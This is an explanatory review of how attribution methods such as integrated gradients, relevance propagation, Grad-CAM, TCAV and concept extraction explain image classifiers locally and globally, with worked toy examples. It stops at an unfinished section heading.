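# Global attribution accounts of how image classifiers compute their outputs, compared with local explanations

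## What does a local explanation say, and what would a global one add?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, which might include "junco", "foxhound" and "tiger cat". Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. No programmer writes down what a junco looks like, so anyone who wants to know why the network classified a picture as a junco has to examine the trained network.

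Attribution methods are among the most popular tools for explaining image classifiers. An attribution is a score for how much a pixel, or a component inside the network, contributed to a chosen output. Pixel scores can be displayed over the image as a heatmap. A heatmap is a local explanation, an account of why the model gave its output for one image. A global explanation has to hold across a class of images or a whole dataset. Some researchers also present global attribution as a description of how the network works in general. That claim goes well beyond what any single heatmap supports, and judging it requires some understanding of how the network computes its output from the pixels.

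### From pixels to logits

A colour picture reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit's activation is its value for a given picture, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

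*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examined a typical early image classifier, with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. The network was trained on 1.2 million images in 1000 classes, and its last layer had one output for each class. To generate pictures typical of a class, the paper used logits rather than probabilities, because a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' logits fall. Later work on attribution often explains the logit too.

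A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A unit in an early layer depends on only a few neighbouring pixels. Deeper units combine the outputs of neighbouring units in the previous layer, so the patch of the image that can affect them (their receptive field) grows with each layer.

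A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then use attention, which updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, where the weights depend on the picture. A patch in one corner can therefore affect the token for the opposite corner in the first layer, which can't happen in a convolutional network with small filters.

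The two designs still have a lot in common for attribution. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) describes both as a series of layers followed by a classification head. Each layer is a residual convolutional block in a ResNet, a widely used convolutional family, and a transformer encoder block in a vision transformer. A method that needs only layers and gradients can in principle run on either, but whether its results carry over from one to the other has to be tested.

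### Four families of attribution

The simplest methods use the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues argued that, close to a given picture, a complicated network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixels, with the gradient as the weights. For each pixel, they took the largest gradient magnitude across the three colour channels. Each map needed one backward pass through the network.

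Gradients are known to miss inputs that can change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although x alone moved the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, is the second family. It needs a baseline x′, a reference state that stands for the absence of evidence, and for pictures they use a black image. The method fades the picture in from the baseline in a straight line, records the gradient all the way along, and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel travelled:

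$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the output under study, i picks out one pixel value, and α runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (the actual picture). In the flat example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and x receives a score of 1, which is the whole change. This holds generally, and the property is known as completeness:

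$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the picture, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and completeness can be used to check whether the steps were fine enough.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begins at the other end. It takes the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. If unit k holds relevance R_k, and unit i fed it the amount a_i w_ik (activation times weight), then the basic rule passes back a proportional share:

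$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the units above it. Bach and colleagues present the method as a set of constraints that many rules satisfy. They show that conserving the total does not guarantee a sensible explanation by constructing a rule that conserves it but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction.

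Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) traces the gradient of the class logit back only to the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. It averages this gradient over all positions of each feature map and uses the average as the map's weight. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero. In the older networks VGG and AlexNet, it has 14 by 14 cells and is then stretched to cover the picture. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap separates the two. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that it leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, so they multiply it by a finer gradient map to bring out the stripes.

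None of the four methods is neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on choices such as the baseline, the path or the conservation rule, and that a heatmap has meaning only relative to those choices. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A heatmap can therefore be "correct" only in the sense that it follows its own method's definition without error, and two correct heatmaps of the same picture may look quite different.

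### A classifier with three pixels

A very small case makes this visible. Take a picture of three pixels, A, B and C, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 10 (white), and a classifier with one linear layer:

logit = 3A − 2B + 5C + 3

For the picture A = 4, B = 1, C = 0 the logit is 12 − 2 + 0 + 3 = 13. Grad-CAM has no counterpart here, since there are no feature maps. The other three families give these scores:

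| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 5 | – |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 12 | −2 | 0 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −18 | 18 | −50 | −50 |
| Relevance propagation, constant shared equally | 13 | −1 | 1 | 13 |

The gradient ranks C highest because brightening C would raise the logit fastest. With a black baseline, C gets zero because it is already black, and A gets nearly all the attribution. These scores are weight times value, the contribution that *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* assigns to each input of a linear model. With a white baseline, C matters most, because a white picture would have scored 63 and C's darkness lowered that by 50. All four rows are correct, but a reader who sees only the colours, without the method and the baseline, could draw opposite conclusions about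 C.

From the black-baseline row, a reader can correctly predict that blackening A would lower the logit by exactly 12. This works because the classifier is linear, and it can fail for even simple nonlinear functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ and none to x₂, yet setting x₂ to zero would also lower the output from 1 to 0. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods do not compute what would happen under an intervention, and that their scores become causal only under further assumptions that authors seldom state.

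The table also does not show whether the classifier treated A as an eye or as a speck of glare, or whether A would matter in another picture.

### Several meanings of "global"

Most authors agree on what a local explanation is, but they define a global one differently. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), a review of more than 50 surveys, defines a global explanation as one that covers the model and its logic as a whole. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses a less demanding definition, in which global attribution is the importance of features over all samples in a dataset. This definition works for a table of patients, where the third column is always blood pressure, but it works poorly for photographs, because the pixel in row 50, column 80 may be sky in one picture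 and beak in the next. A global account of an image classifier therefore usually needs a unit other than the pixel. Most proposals use concepts, which are recurring visual features that researchers locate in the network's activations.

In *Decompose the model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) further distinguish class-wise accounts from dataset-wide ones. A class-wise account covers the images of one class and shows, for example, which concepts matter for "zebra". Kim and colleagues place two established concept methods, TCAV and ACE, in this group. A dataset-wide account uses one set of concepts for all classes, so it can show what classes share. In their analysis of ResNet50, "house finch" and "junco" both draw on a concept that the researchers label "bird chest". Two separate class-wise accounts could each contain such a concept without anyone noticing that it was the same one.

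Kim and colleagues also want an account that runs through all the layers, from the lowest to the class output, which they call mechanistic interpretability. How many images an account covers is independent of how many layers it covers. They describe some earlier methods as tracing several layers but only for one class at a time, and others as generalising over many images but interpreting a single layer. They claim to be the first to combine the two in vision, using graphs of attribution scores between concepts, though their example graphs show six of ResNet50's sixteen blocks. Whether such a graph counts as "mechanistic" depends on criteria beyond how many images and layers it covers.

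"Local" and "global" also have an older technical usage that can mislead readers, because both terms describe attributions for a single image. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) follows Ancona and colleagues in calling the gradient a "local" attribution and the gradient multiplied by the input a "global" one. The gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, and multiplying it by the input estimates how much the output would change if the feature went to zero. In the three-pixel table, the first row is local in this sense and the second is global.

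### Where, what and how

Three questions recur in this literature: where in the image the evidence lies, what the model encodes, and how its layers combine what they encode into an answer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) set out the first two in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Heatmaps show where the evidence lies. The methods the paper calls global address what the model encodes by finding or synthesising images to which a given unit responds strongly, but they do not show whether the network used that unit for a particular prediction.

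Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates age from faces. For three people in three age groups, the heatmaps all highlight the eyes, but the evidence there differs. Based on the units involved, they attribute the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest largely to heavy wrinkles around the eyes and on the lids.

Their other example is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape was decisive. Their method extends relevance propagation by restricting the backward flow to one channel (the output of one filter) at a time, which splits the heatmap into parts. For this picture, the most relevant part was a dotted texture on the bird's body. The researchers acknowledge that the names "dots", "red spot"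 and "black eyes" are their interpretations of example pictures. Still, the method separates contributions that the ordinary heatmap adds together and that a reader could not recover from the total.

The three-pixel classifier shows why it is harder to determine how the layers combine the evidence. Suppose two engineers each build it with a hidden layer of two units. In the first design, one unit computes 3A − 2B, the other computes 5C, and the logit is their sum plus 3. In the second, one unit computes 3A + 5C, the other computes 2B, and the logit is the first minus the second, plus 3. Only the first network has a unit that weighs A against B. For the picture above, setting the first unit's output to zero lowers the logit to 3 in the first network and to 1 in the second.

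Yet the two networks give the same logit for every possible picture, so their gradients and integrated gradients also agree for every picture, and no number of heatmaps would distinguish them. Sundararajan and colleagues require that any networks with identical outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that attributions therefore ignore every aspect of the implementation, including the architecture. The requirement is reasonable for assigning credit to pixels, but it prevents the method from providing information about the inside of the network, at least when the scores go all the way back to the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have not addressed the interactions between features or the logic of the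 network.

Relevance propagation does not obey the axiom. For example, the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) have the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 both return 1, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline give 1.5 and −0.5 for each. The proportional rule above, with the constants left out of the shares, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for one network but 2 and −1 for the other. The heatmap therefore depends on the wiring, but a reader cannot recover the wiring from the two pairs of numbers alone. Any information about the wiring is in the relevance of the intermediate units, which the pixel map sums over.

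Real heatmaps leave the same gap. Achtibat and colleagues observe that heatmaps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. A thousand error-free heatmaps of this kind would establish fairly well where the evidence for birds lies. But they would be equally consistent with a network that detects a black eye and a red stripe separately and adds the two, and with a network that has a single unit for the whole head.

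## What is learned by combining heatmaps from many images?

A person can carefully study ten heatmaps but hardly a thousand, and a pattern in the classifier's behavior that affects one image in five is easy to miss in a small sample. Researchers therefore condense large sets of local explanations by averaging them, selecting representative ones or sorting them into groups. Each method must account for the same pixel position showing different things in different images.

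### Averages and representative cases

Averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel works if the images are aligned. Chest X-rays nearly are, since the heart is always in roughly the same place. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, built a classifier that produces a map of the evidence for each disease and then decides from that map alone, using a linear classifier. Their global explanation of a disease combines an average map, which the network learns during training, with the linear weights. On X-rays to which they had added artificial clues, this explanation revealed that the network relied on them. An ordinary classifier's decisions don't have to pass through its heatmaps, so an average of them isn't guaranteed to show what the classifier relies on. For photographs of birds in varied poses, the average would probably also be a blur.

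Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, proposed showing the user a few well-chosen cases instead. Their method LIME explains one prediction by hiding parts of the input at random and fitting a weighted sum to the classifier's responses. SP-LIME then chooses which of these explanations to show. It starts from a table in which W_ij is the size of feature j's weight in case i, and gives each feature an overall importance I_j. Within a budget of B cases, it looks for the set V that covers the most importance:

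$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j$$

SP-LIME uses a greedy search, adding at each step the case that contributes the most new importance. Each feature counts only once, so the user doesn't get a set of near-identical explanations. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations give weight only to a horse's head and 20 only to a watermark, and that every weight is 1. The importances are √80 ≈ 8.9 and √20 ≈ 4.5, and with a budget of two, SP-LIME shows one case of each kind. The user learns that the classifier relies on both features, but not that it relies on the horse's head four times as often.

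For photographs, the columns of this table don't correspond from one image to the next any better than pixels do. LIME's image features are superpixels, small regions of similar colour, and the twelfth superpixel of one photograph is unrelated to the twelfth of another.

### Clustering heatmaps: Spectral Relevance Analysis

Clustering keeps the proportions that SP-LIME discards. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) introduced the best-known example, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around it. A "Clever Hans" classifier likewise gets its answers from cues that have nothing to do with the task.

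SpRAy computes a heatmap for each image of one class by layer-wise relevance propagation, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and links each one to those most similar to it. Spectral clustering then searches the resulting graph for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. It uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two heatmaps are linked. If the graph consists of exactly k separate pieces, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. If the pieces are only nearly separate, k eigenvalues are close to zero and the next is clearly larger, and this gap suggests how many groups to look for. The method is only semi-automated, because a person then has to look at heatmaps from each group and work out what they have in common.

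The famous finding came from a horse classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a deep network. In one group of horse pictures, the relevance lay on a source tag, a line of text saying where the photograph came from. According to Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, about 20% of the horse training images have such a watermark. Test pictures from the same collection can carry the same tags, so a classifier that relies on them can still score well. The Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), a press release on the work, gives a similar case, in which a classifier recognised trains by their rails.

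SpRAy showed why it is useful to examine many heatmaps together, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) soon addressed similar flaws in datasets with millions of images. However, SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so a watermark that appears in different corners of different images would probably end up in several clusters, as Hinns and Martens note. Clustering concept scores avoids this problem, but someone has to find the concepts first.

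### Naming the parts: Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens replace a pixel's position with the name of the part it belongs to. In their Segment Attribution Tables, a separate segmentation model outlines parts such as "eyes" or "mane" in each picture, and each part's score is the average attribution over its pixels:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\,A(x,y)$$

A is the heatmap, M_i is 1 inside part i and 0 elsewhere, and Z_i is the number of pixels in the part. The method then drops the sign and ranks the parts within each picture, with rank 1 for the highest score. Ranks can be compared between pictures whose heatmaps differ in overall strength. They also show how a part's score compares with the scores of other parts. An earlier method, Global Saliency, lacked this comparison because it averaged over a single part chosen in advance. For example, a score of 15 for ink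 marks on a patient's skin is hard to interpret without the lesion's score.

Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT to suggest twelve characteristic parts of a Chihuahua, edited the list, and used 100 photographs to rank the parts by their importance to the convolutional network VGG16. The eyes ranked first under all six attribution methods. Hinns and Martens caution that this agreement can mislead, because a part that the segmentation model fails to detect in a picture goes to the bottom of that picture's ranking. The segmentation model detected teeth in only 26 pictures. Under one attribution method, teeth had an average rank of 2.65 in those 26 pictures, slightly better than the nose, but 7.8 across all 100. Readers therefore need to know whether a summary measures how much a part matters when it is visible or how much it matters overall.

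A second experiment tested whether the tables could detect a known shortcut. Hinns and Martens trained small networks to tell horses from zebras, stamped a watermark into a random corner of some of the zebra training pictures, and varied the share of stamped pictures. They then ranked twelve parts, including the watermark, on a fully watermarked version of the test set:

| Zebra training pictures with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
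|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 |
| 10% | 9.74 |
| 15% | 4.98 |
| 20% | 3.88 |
| 25% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.92 |

When 25% of the zebras in training had a watermark, it already ranked near the top, but accuracy on the clean and watermarked test sets differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The difference reached 50 points when every zebra in training had one. Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables reveal a reliance that accuracy hides. The figures also fit a less favorable interpretation, that a part can rank high and still decide the classification of very few images. The watermark was in the table only because Hinns and Martens had put it on the list in place of the neck, and an analyst who didn't suspect a watermark might have left it out.

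### From edited pictures to sentences: GIFT

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a fixed list, and it tests its conclusions. It starts from counterfactual images instead of heatmaps. For each image, a generative model searches for a small, realistic change that makes the classifier switch to another class. A second model describes the change in words, such as "the red thing became purple". A large language model then takes all these descriptions, and the classes before and after each change, and proposes general rules. The language model has no access to the classifier and may make things up.

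The last stage therefore tests each rule by using an image editor to add the feature to pictures that lack it and remove it from pictures that have it, then recording how the classifier responds. One measure, the causal concept effect, is the average change in the output, which counts as 1 if the classifier predicts the class in question and 0 otherwise. The other is the share of pictures in which adding the feature makes the classifier predict the class or removing it stops that prediction. This share estimates the probability that the feature is a necessary and sufficient cause of the prediction.

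In preprints of the work from 2024 and 2025, Zablocki and colleagues report three tests. The first used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. They trained one convolutional network and one vision transformer on each of six hidden rules, such as "contains a yellow rubber object". GIFT ranked the true rule first in 11 of the 12 cases. In the one failure, the hidden rule was "red metal object" and GIFT proposed "red object" and "metal object", with effects of 43% and 12%. The researchers combined the two by hand and measured an effect of 62%. As few as three image pairs were enough for the language model, but GIFT got only 4 of the 12 cases right when the captions described each picture separately instead of the change between them.

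The second test used a convolutional network that labels faces "old" or "young", and correlation and intervention gave different rankings of the features. Of the features GIFT proposed, a receding hairline had the strongest statistical association with "old", but editing it determined the class in only 5% of the pictures. Glasses had a much weaker association, but editing them determined the class in 16%. Editing glasses together with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes raised this to only 29%. Zablocki and colleagues take the low figures for single features as a sign that the classifier is robust, but the figures would also be low if the image editor only partly removed a feature such as the hairline.

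The third test used a classifier of driving scenes that had been trained on biased data to answer "cannot turn right" whenever there were vehicles on the left. GIFT needed about 20 image pairs to find this bias. "Dense traffic in left lane" had an effect of 45%, close to the 51% for "dense traffic" in general. In an earlier study, 35% of people who inspected the counterfactual images themselves missed the bias.

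A rule that survives the editing stage is a causal claim about how images affect the classifier's output, which cannot be established from clusters or tables of ranks alone. But the rule covers only inputs and outputs. Editing pixels doesn't reveal what the network does between receiving them and producing its answer.

### Counting sufficient patches

Summaries can also compare networks. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, measured how much of a picture each of 13 networks needs. They divided each of 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations. Each of these is a set of patches that keeps the class probability at 90% or more of its original value when the rest of the picture is blurred, but no longer does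 so if any patch is removed. One picture can have several such sets. They then kept removing patches from each set, one at a time, and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original probability.

| Network | Sufficient sets per picture | Patches per set | Smaller sets that keep half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
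| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Swin-T's confidence tends to fall gradually as patches are removed, which Jiang and colleagues call compositional behaviour. They call ResNet50's behaviour disjunctive because its confidence drops quickly when patches are removed from any one set, but the network can use a different set instead. The distilled DeiT-S, a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, behaves much more like that network.

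ConvNeXt-T has no attention but still resembles the transformers in the last column, so attention alone does not explain the difference. To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues retrained networks with one component changed. Normalisation, a step that rescales activations between layers, mattered most. Transformers usually rescale across channels, whereas the batch normalisation common in older convolutional networks handles each channel separately. Switching to batch normalisation cut the count from 3,090 to 673 in a ConvNeXt with smaller filters, and from 4,276 to 943 in a Swin transformer with smaller attention windows.

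Jiang and colleagues also made heatmaps with one network and tested another network on the highlighted regions. Regions highlighted using older convolutional networks scored well with every type of network, but regions highlighted using ConvNeXt scored much lower with the older ones. The researchers infer that the older networks use fewer features, and that newer networks probably use most of those features too.

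The link between normalisation and the counts is well supported, because retraining with a single change is a controlled experiment. The counts describe how networks respond to partly blurred pictures. Jiang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the link arises because batch normalisation lets a few channels with large activations dominate. To support this, they inspected activations in the last block of the network, because patch counts could not have shown it. They add that any of the networks may show either behaviour on a particular picture, and that the differences appear only over a large dataset.

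### When the scores cancel

Even a summary of perfectly accurate scores can hide an input that matters everywhere. Suppose that a classifier's output depends on two features, s and t, through f = s × t. In the dataset s is always 1, while t is +1 in half of the pictures and −1 in the other half. Take gradient times input as the attribution. The gradient of f with respect to s is t, so s scores t × 1. The gradient with respect to t is s, which is 1, so t scores the same:

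| Pictures | Output f | Attribution to s | Attribution to t |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t = −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average s appears to contribute nothing because its positive and negative contributions cancel across pictures, yet setting it to 0 would change the classifier's output for every picture. Averaging absolute values corrects this, provided that they are taken before the pictures are combined. Segment Attribution Tables remove the sign for each picture separately, so they would show that s matters, though opposite signs within one part of a picture still cancel.

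The effects of interventions can also cancel when averaged over many pictures. Removing s lowers f by 1 in half of the pictures and raises it by 1 in the others, so the average effect is zero. GIFT's causal concept effect is also a signed average. In their first preprint, Zablocki and colleagues took its absolute value only after averaging, which doesn't prevent cancellation. Their later version adds the probability measure, which counts each direction separately. If a feature pushes half of the pictures into a class and the other half out of it, its causal concept effect is zero but its probability is 50% in each direction. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) changes a property of a picture gradually and measures the size of the gradient, which also keeps opposite effects from cancelling.

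Average absolute scores show that s and t both matter, but not how they combine. If the output were s + t instead of their product, both gradients would be 1, so s would score 1 in every picture and t would score +1 or −1. The average absolute scores would again be 1 and 1. Clustering the pairs of scores separates the two cases, because the product gives the groups (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the sum gives (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the score of s changes sign with t, there is good reason to suspect an interaction.

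The groups still don't show that f multiplies s and t. The function g = t(1 + s²)/2 has the same value and gradients as f when s = 1, so attributions that depend only on these are the same for both functions in every picture, as are the averages and clusters. But if s were −1, f would change sign and g would not. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline do separate the two, because they also use values of s between 0 and 1. They give s half of the output under f and a third under g, but a reader can't work out either formula from its fraction.

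Even if we knew the formula, we would not know which internal steps the network uses to compute it, as with the two versions of the three-pixel classifier. A network could compute s × t as ((s + t)² − (s − t)²)/4, with no unit that multiplies s by t. Summaries of input attributions can therefore provide evidence that s matters, and in how many pictures, but showing which units combine s with t requires evidence from inside the network.

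## Which internal units should a global account be written in?

For each image, a layer of a classifier produces a long list of numbers, and an account of the layer has to divide that list into meaningful parts. The simplest way is to take each number separately, as a neuron. Another is to use directions, which are fixed mixtures of all the numbers, such as "twice the first minus the third". A layer with 2,048 channels has 2,048 neurons but an unlimited number of directions, so an account can describe only some of them. Later claims depend on which units are chosen. For example, "the beak unit raises the junco logit" relies on the claim that the layer has a beak unit.

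### Single neurons

A clear advantage of neurons is that the network actually computes them. In a convolutional network, "neuron" usually means a whole channel. The Distill article *Curve Detectors* describes a family of neurons in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier, that respond to curves and together cover every orientation. The article argues that any second function these neurons have must be rare, based partly on images that activate them weakly as well as strongly.

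Inspecting every neuron by hand takes too long, so researchers have automated the naming of neurons. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* explains how Network Dissection names the filters of a VGG-16 network that classifies scenes. For each filter, the method marks the areas where the activation is in its top 1%. A segmentation model marks the areas where each of many concepts appears. A concept's score is the overlap between its areas and the filter's, divided by the total area they cover together. If a filter's areas contain 300 pixels, lamps cover 200, and 100 pixels are in both, the score for "lamp" is 100/400 = 0.25. The method names the filter after the concept with the highest score.

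CLIP-Dissect works with whole pictures. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as recording a neuron's activation for every picture in a collection, then looking for the word whose fit to each picture most closely matches those activations. The method measures fit using CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

Some neurons are hard to name because they respond to things with nothing obvious in common. The best-known example, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. These "polysemantic" neurons are the main reason much of the field turned from neurons to directions.

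### Directions chosen by the user

TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests a concept that the user already has in mind. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and records one layer's activations for both. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, on the side of the stripes. For a zebra picture x with activations a(x), the method computes a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra logit F changes as the activations move slightly along v:

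$$S(x) = \nabla F\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more "stripes" would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures X in which the derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

There are so many activations that a linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets of photographs. Users therefore repeat the procedure with different random sets and compare the scores with those of vectors that separate two random sets.

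The TCAV score counts how often the derivative is positive and ignores its size. A concept with a derivative of +0.01 in 90 pictures and −5 in the other ten gets 0.9. The score also shares the gradient's weakness where the model's output is flat. The concept vector v depends on the user's photographs, so if most of the striped things in them are animals on grass, v will point partly towards grass. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, add that one score for a class discards where in the picture the concept was. A more basic problem is that TCAV, like Segment Attribution Tables, covers only what the user thought to include.

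### Directions found in the activations

In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues automated the search for concepts with ACE. The method cuts the pictures of one class into segments at several resolutions, runs each segment through the network and clusters the activations. It treats each cluster as a candidate concept and scores it with TCAV. Because the segments are run separately, the network processes a wheel or a piece of fur alone on a blank background, which is unlike most of the pictures it was trained on.

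CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, uses rectangular crops and splits their activations into non-negative parts. A crop can then be 0.8 of one concept and 0.3 of another, whereas a clustering method would assign it to a single group. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can repeat the split in an earlier layer. To score a concept, it varies the amounts of all the concepts at random and measures how much of the variation in the logit comes from that one.

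Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, bring these methods into one framework with two steps. They treat finding the concepts as dictionary learning, in which a table of activations A is approximated by a product:

$$A \approx U V^{\top}$$

Each row of A holds the activations for one crop or position, each column of V is a concept vector, and U records how much of each concept is in each row. The methods constrain U and V differently. K-means clustering allows only one concept per row, CRAFT's factorisation allows no negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder keeps most entries of U at zero.

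The step that scores importance is ordinary attribution with concept amounts in place of pixels. Let F be the part of the network after the chosen layer, and u one row of amounts. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero then give concept j the score

$$\varphi_j = u_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha\, u V^{\top})}{\partial u_j}\, d\alpha$$

If only a linear layer with class weights w remains, this reduces to u_j(w · v_j). Gradient times input and setting the concept to zero both give the same number, so these methods agree at the end of a network. In earlier layers they disagree, as they do for pixels. The scores also describe a network that runs on the approximation UVᵀ, which omits whatever the dictionary does not reconstruct.

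Turning these scores into a statement about a class requires another choice. Suppose the last layer has two concept vectors of length 1 at right angles, "stripes" and "grass". Each unit of stripes adds 2 to the zebra logit, and each unit of grass adds 0.1. Three zebra pictures contain 1, 2 and 0 units of stripes and 8, 9 and 10 units of grass, respectively.

| Score over the three pictures | Stripes | Grass |
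|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 1 | 9 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 |
| Average contribution to the logit | 2 | 0.9 |

Grass ranks first by activation, grass and stripes tie under TCAV, and stripes rank first by contribution. Even the last row overstates the importance of grass, which adds between 0.8 and 1.0 to every picture's score. If pictures of other animals contain just as much grass, it does almost nothing to distinguish zebras from them. Using average grass as the baseline, instead of zero, would show this.

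This is one of the single-layer methods that Kim and colleagues criticise in *Decompose the model*. It can show, for example, that "bird chest" raises the junco logit, but not what "bird chest" is made from.

### Scoring channels by relevance

Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues used to split a woodpecker's heatmap into separate parts, can also describe a unit, usually a single channel, over a whole dataset. Most methods illustrate a channel with the pictures that activate it most. Concept Relevance Propagation can instead use the pictures in which the channel received the most relevance for a class. The two selections differ when a channel is strongly active in pictures whose classification hardly depends on it.

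PCX, an extension by Dreyer and colleagues, applies this to all the pictures of a class. It represents each picture as a list of relevance scores, one per channel, and fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the lists. The centre of each Gaussian is a prototype, a typical way the network arrives at that class, and the picture closest to the centre can illustrate it. A new picture that is far from every prototype has an unusual explanation, even if the network classifies it correctly.

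This is close to Spectral Relevance Analysis, but it compares channel scores instead of positions, so watermarked pictures can form one group. The grouping still depends on what the channels respond to. If one channel responds to both watermarks and wire fences, its score alone can't separate the two. Kim, Han and Kwak object that Concept Relevance Propagation is tied to the chosen logit and so produces a separate view for each class.

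### What a unit's strongest pictures leave open

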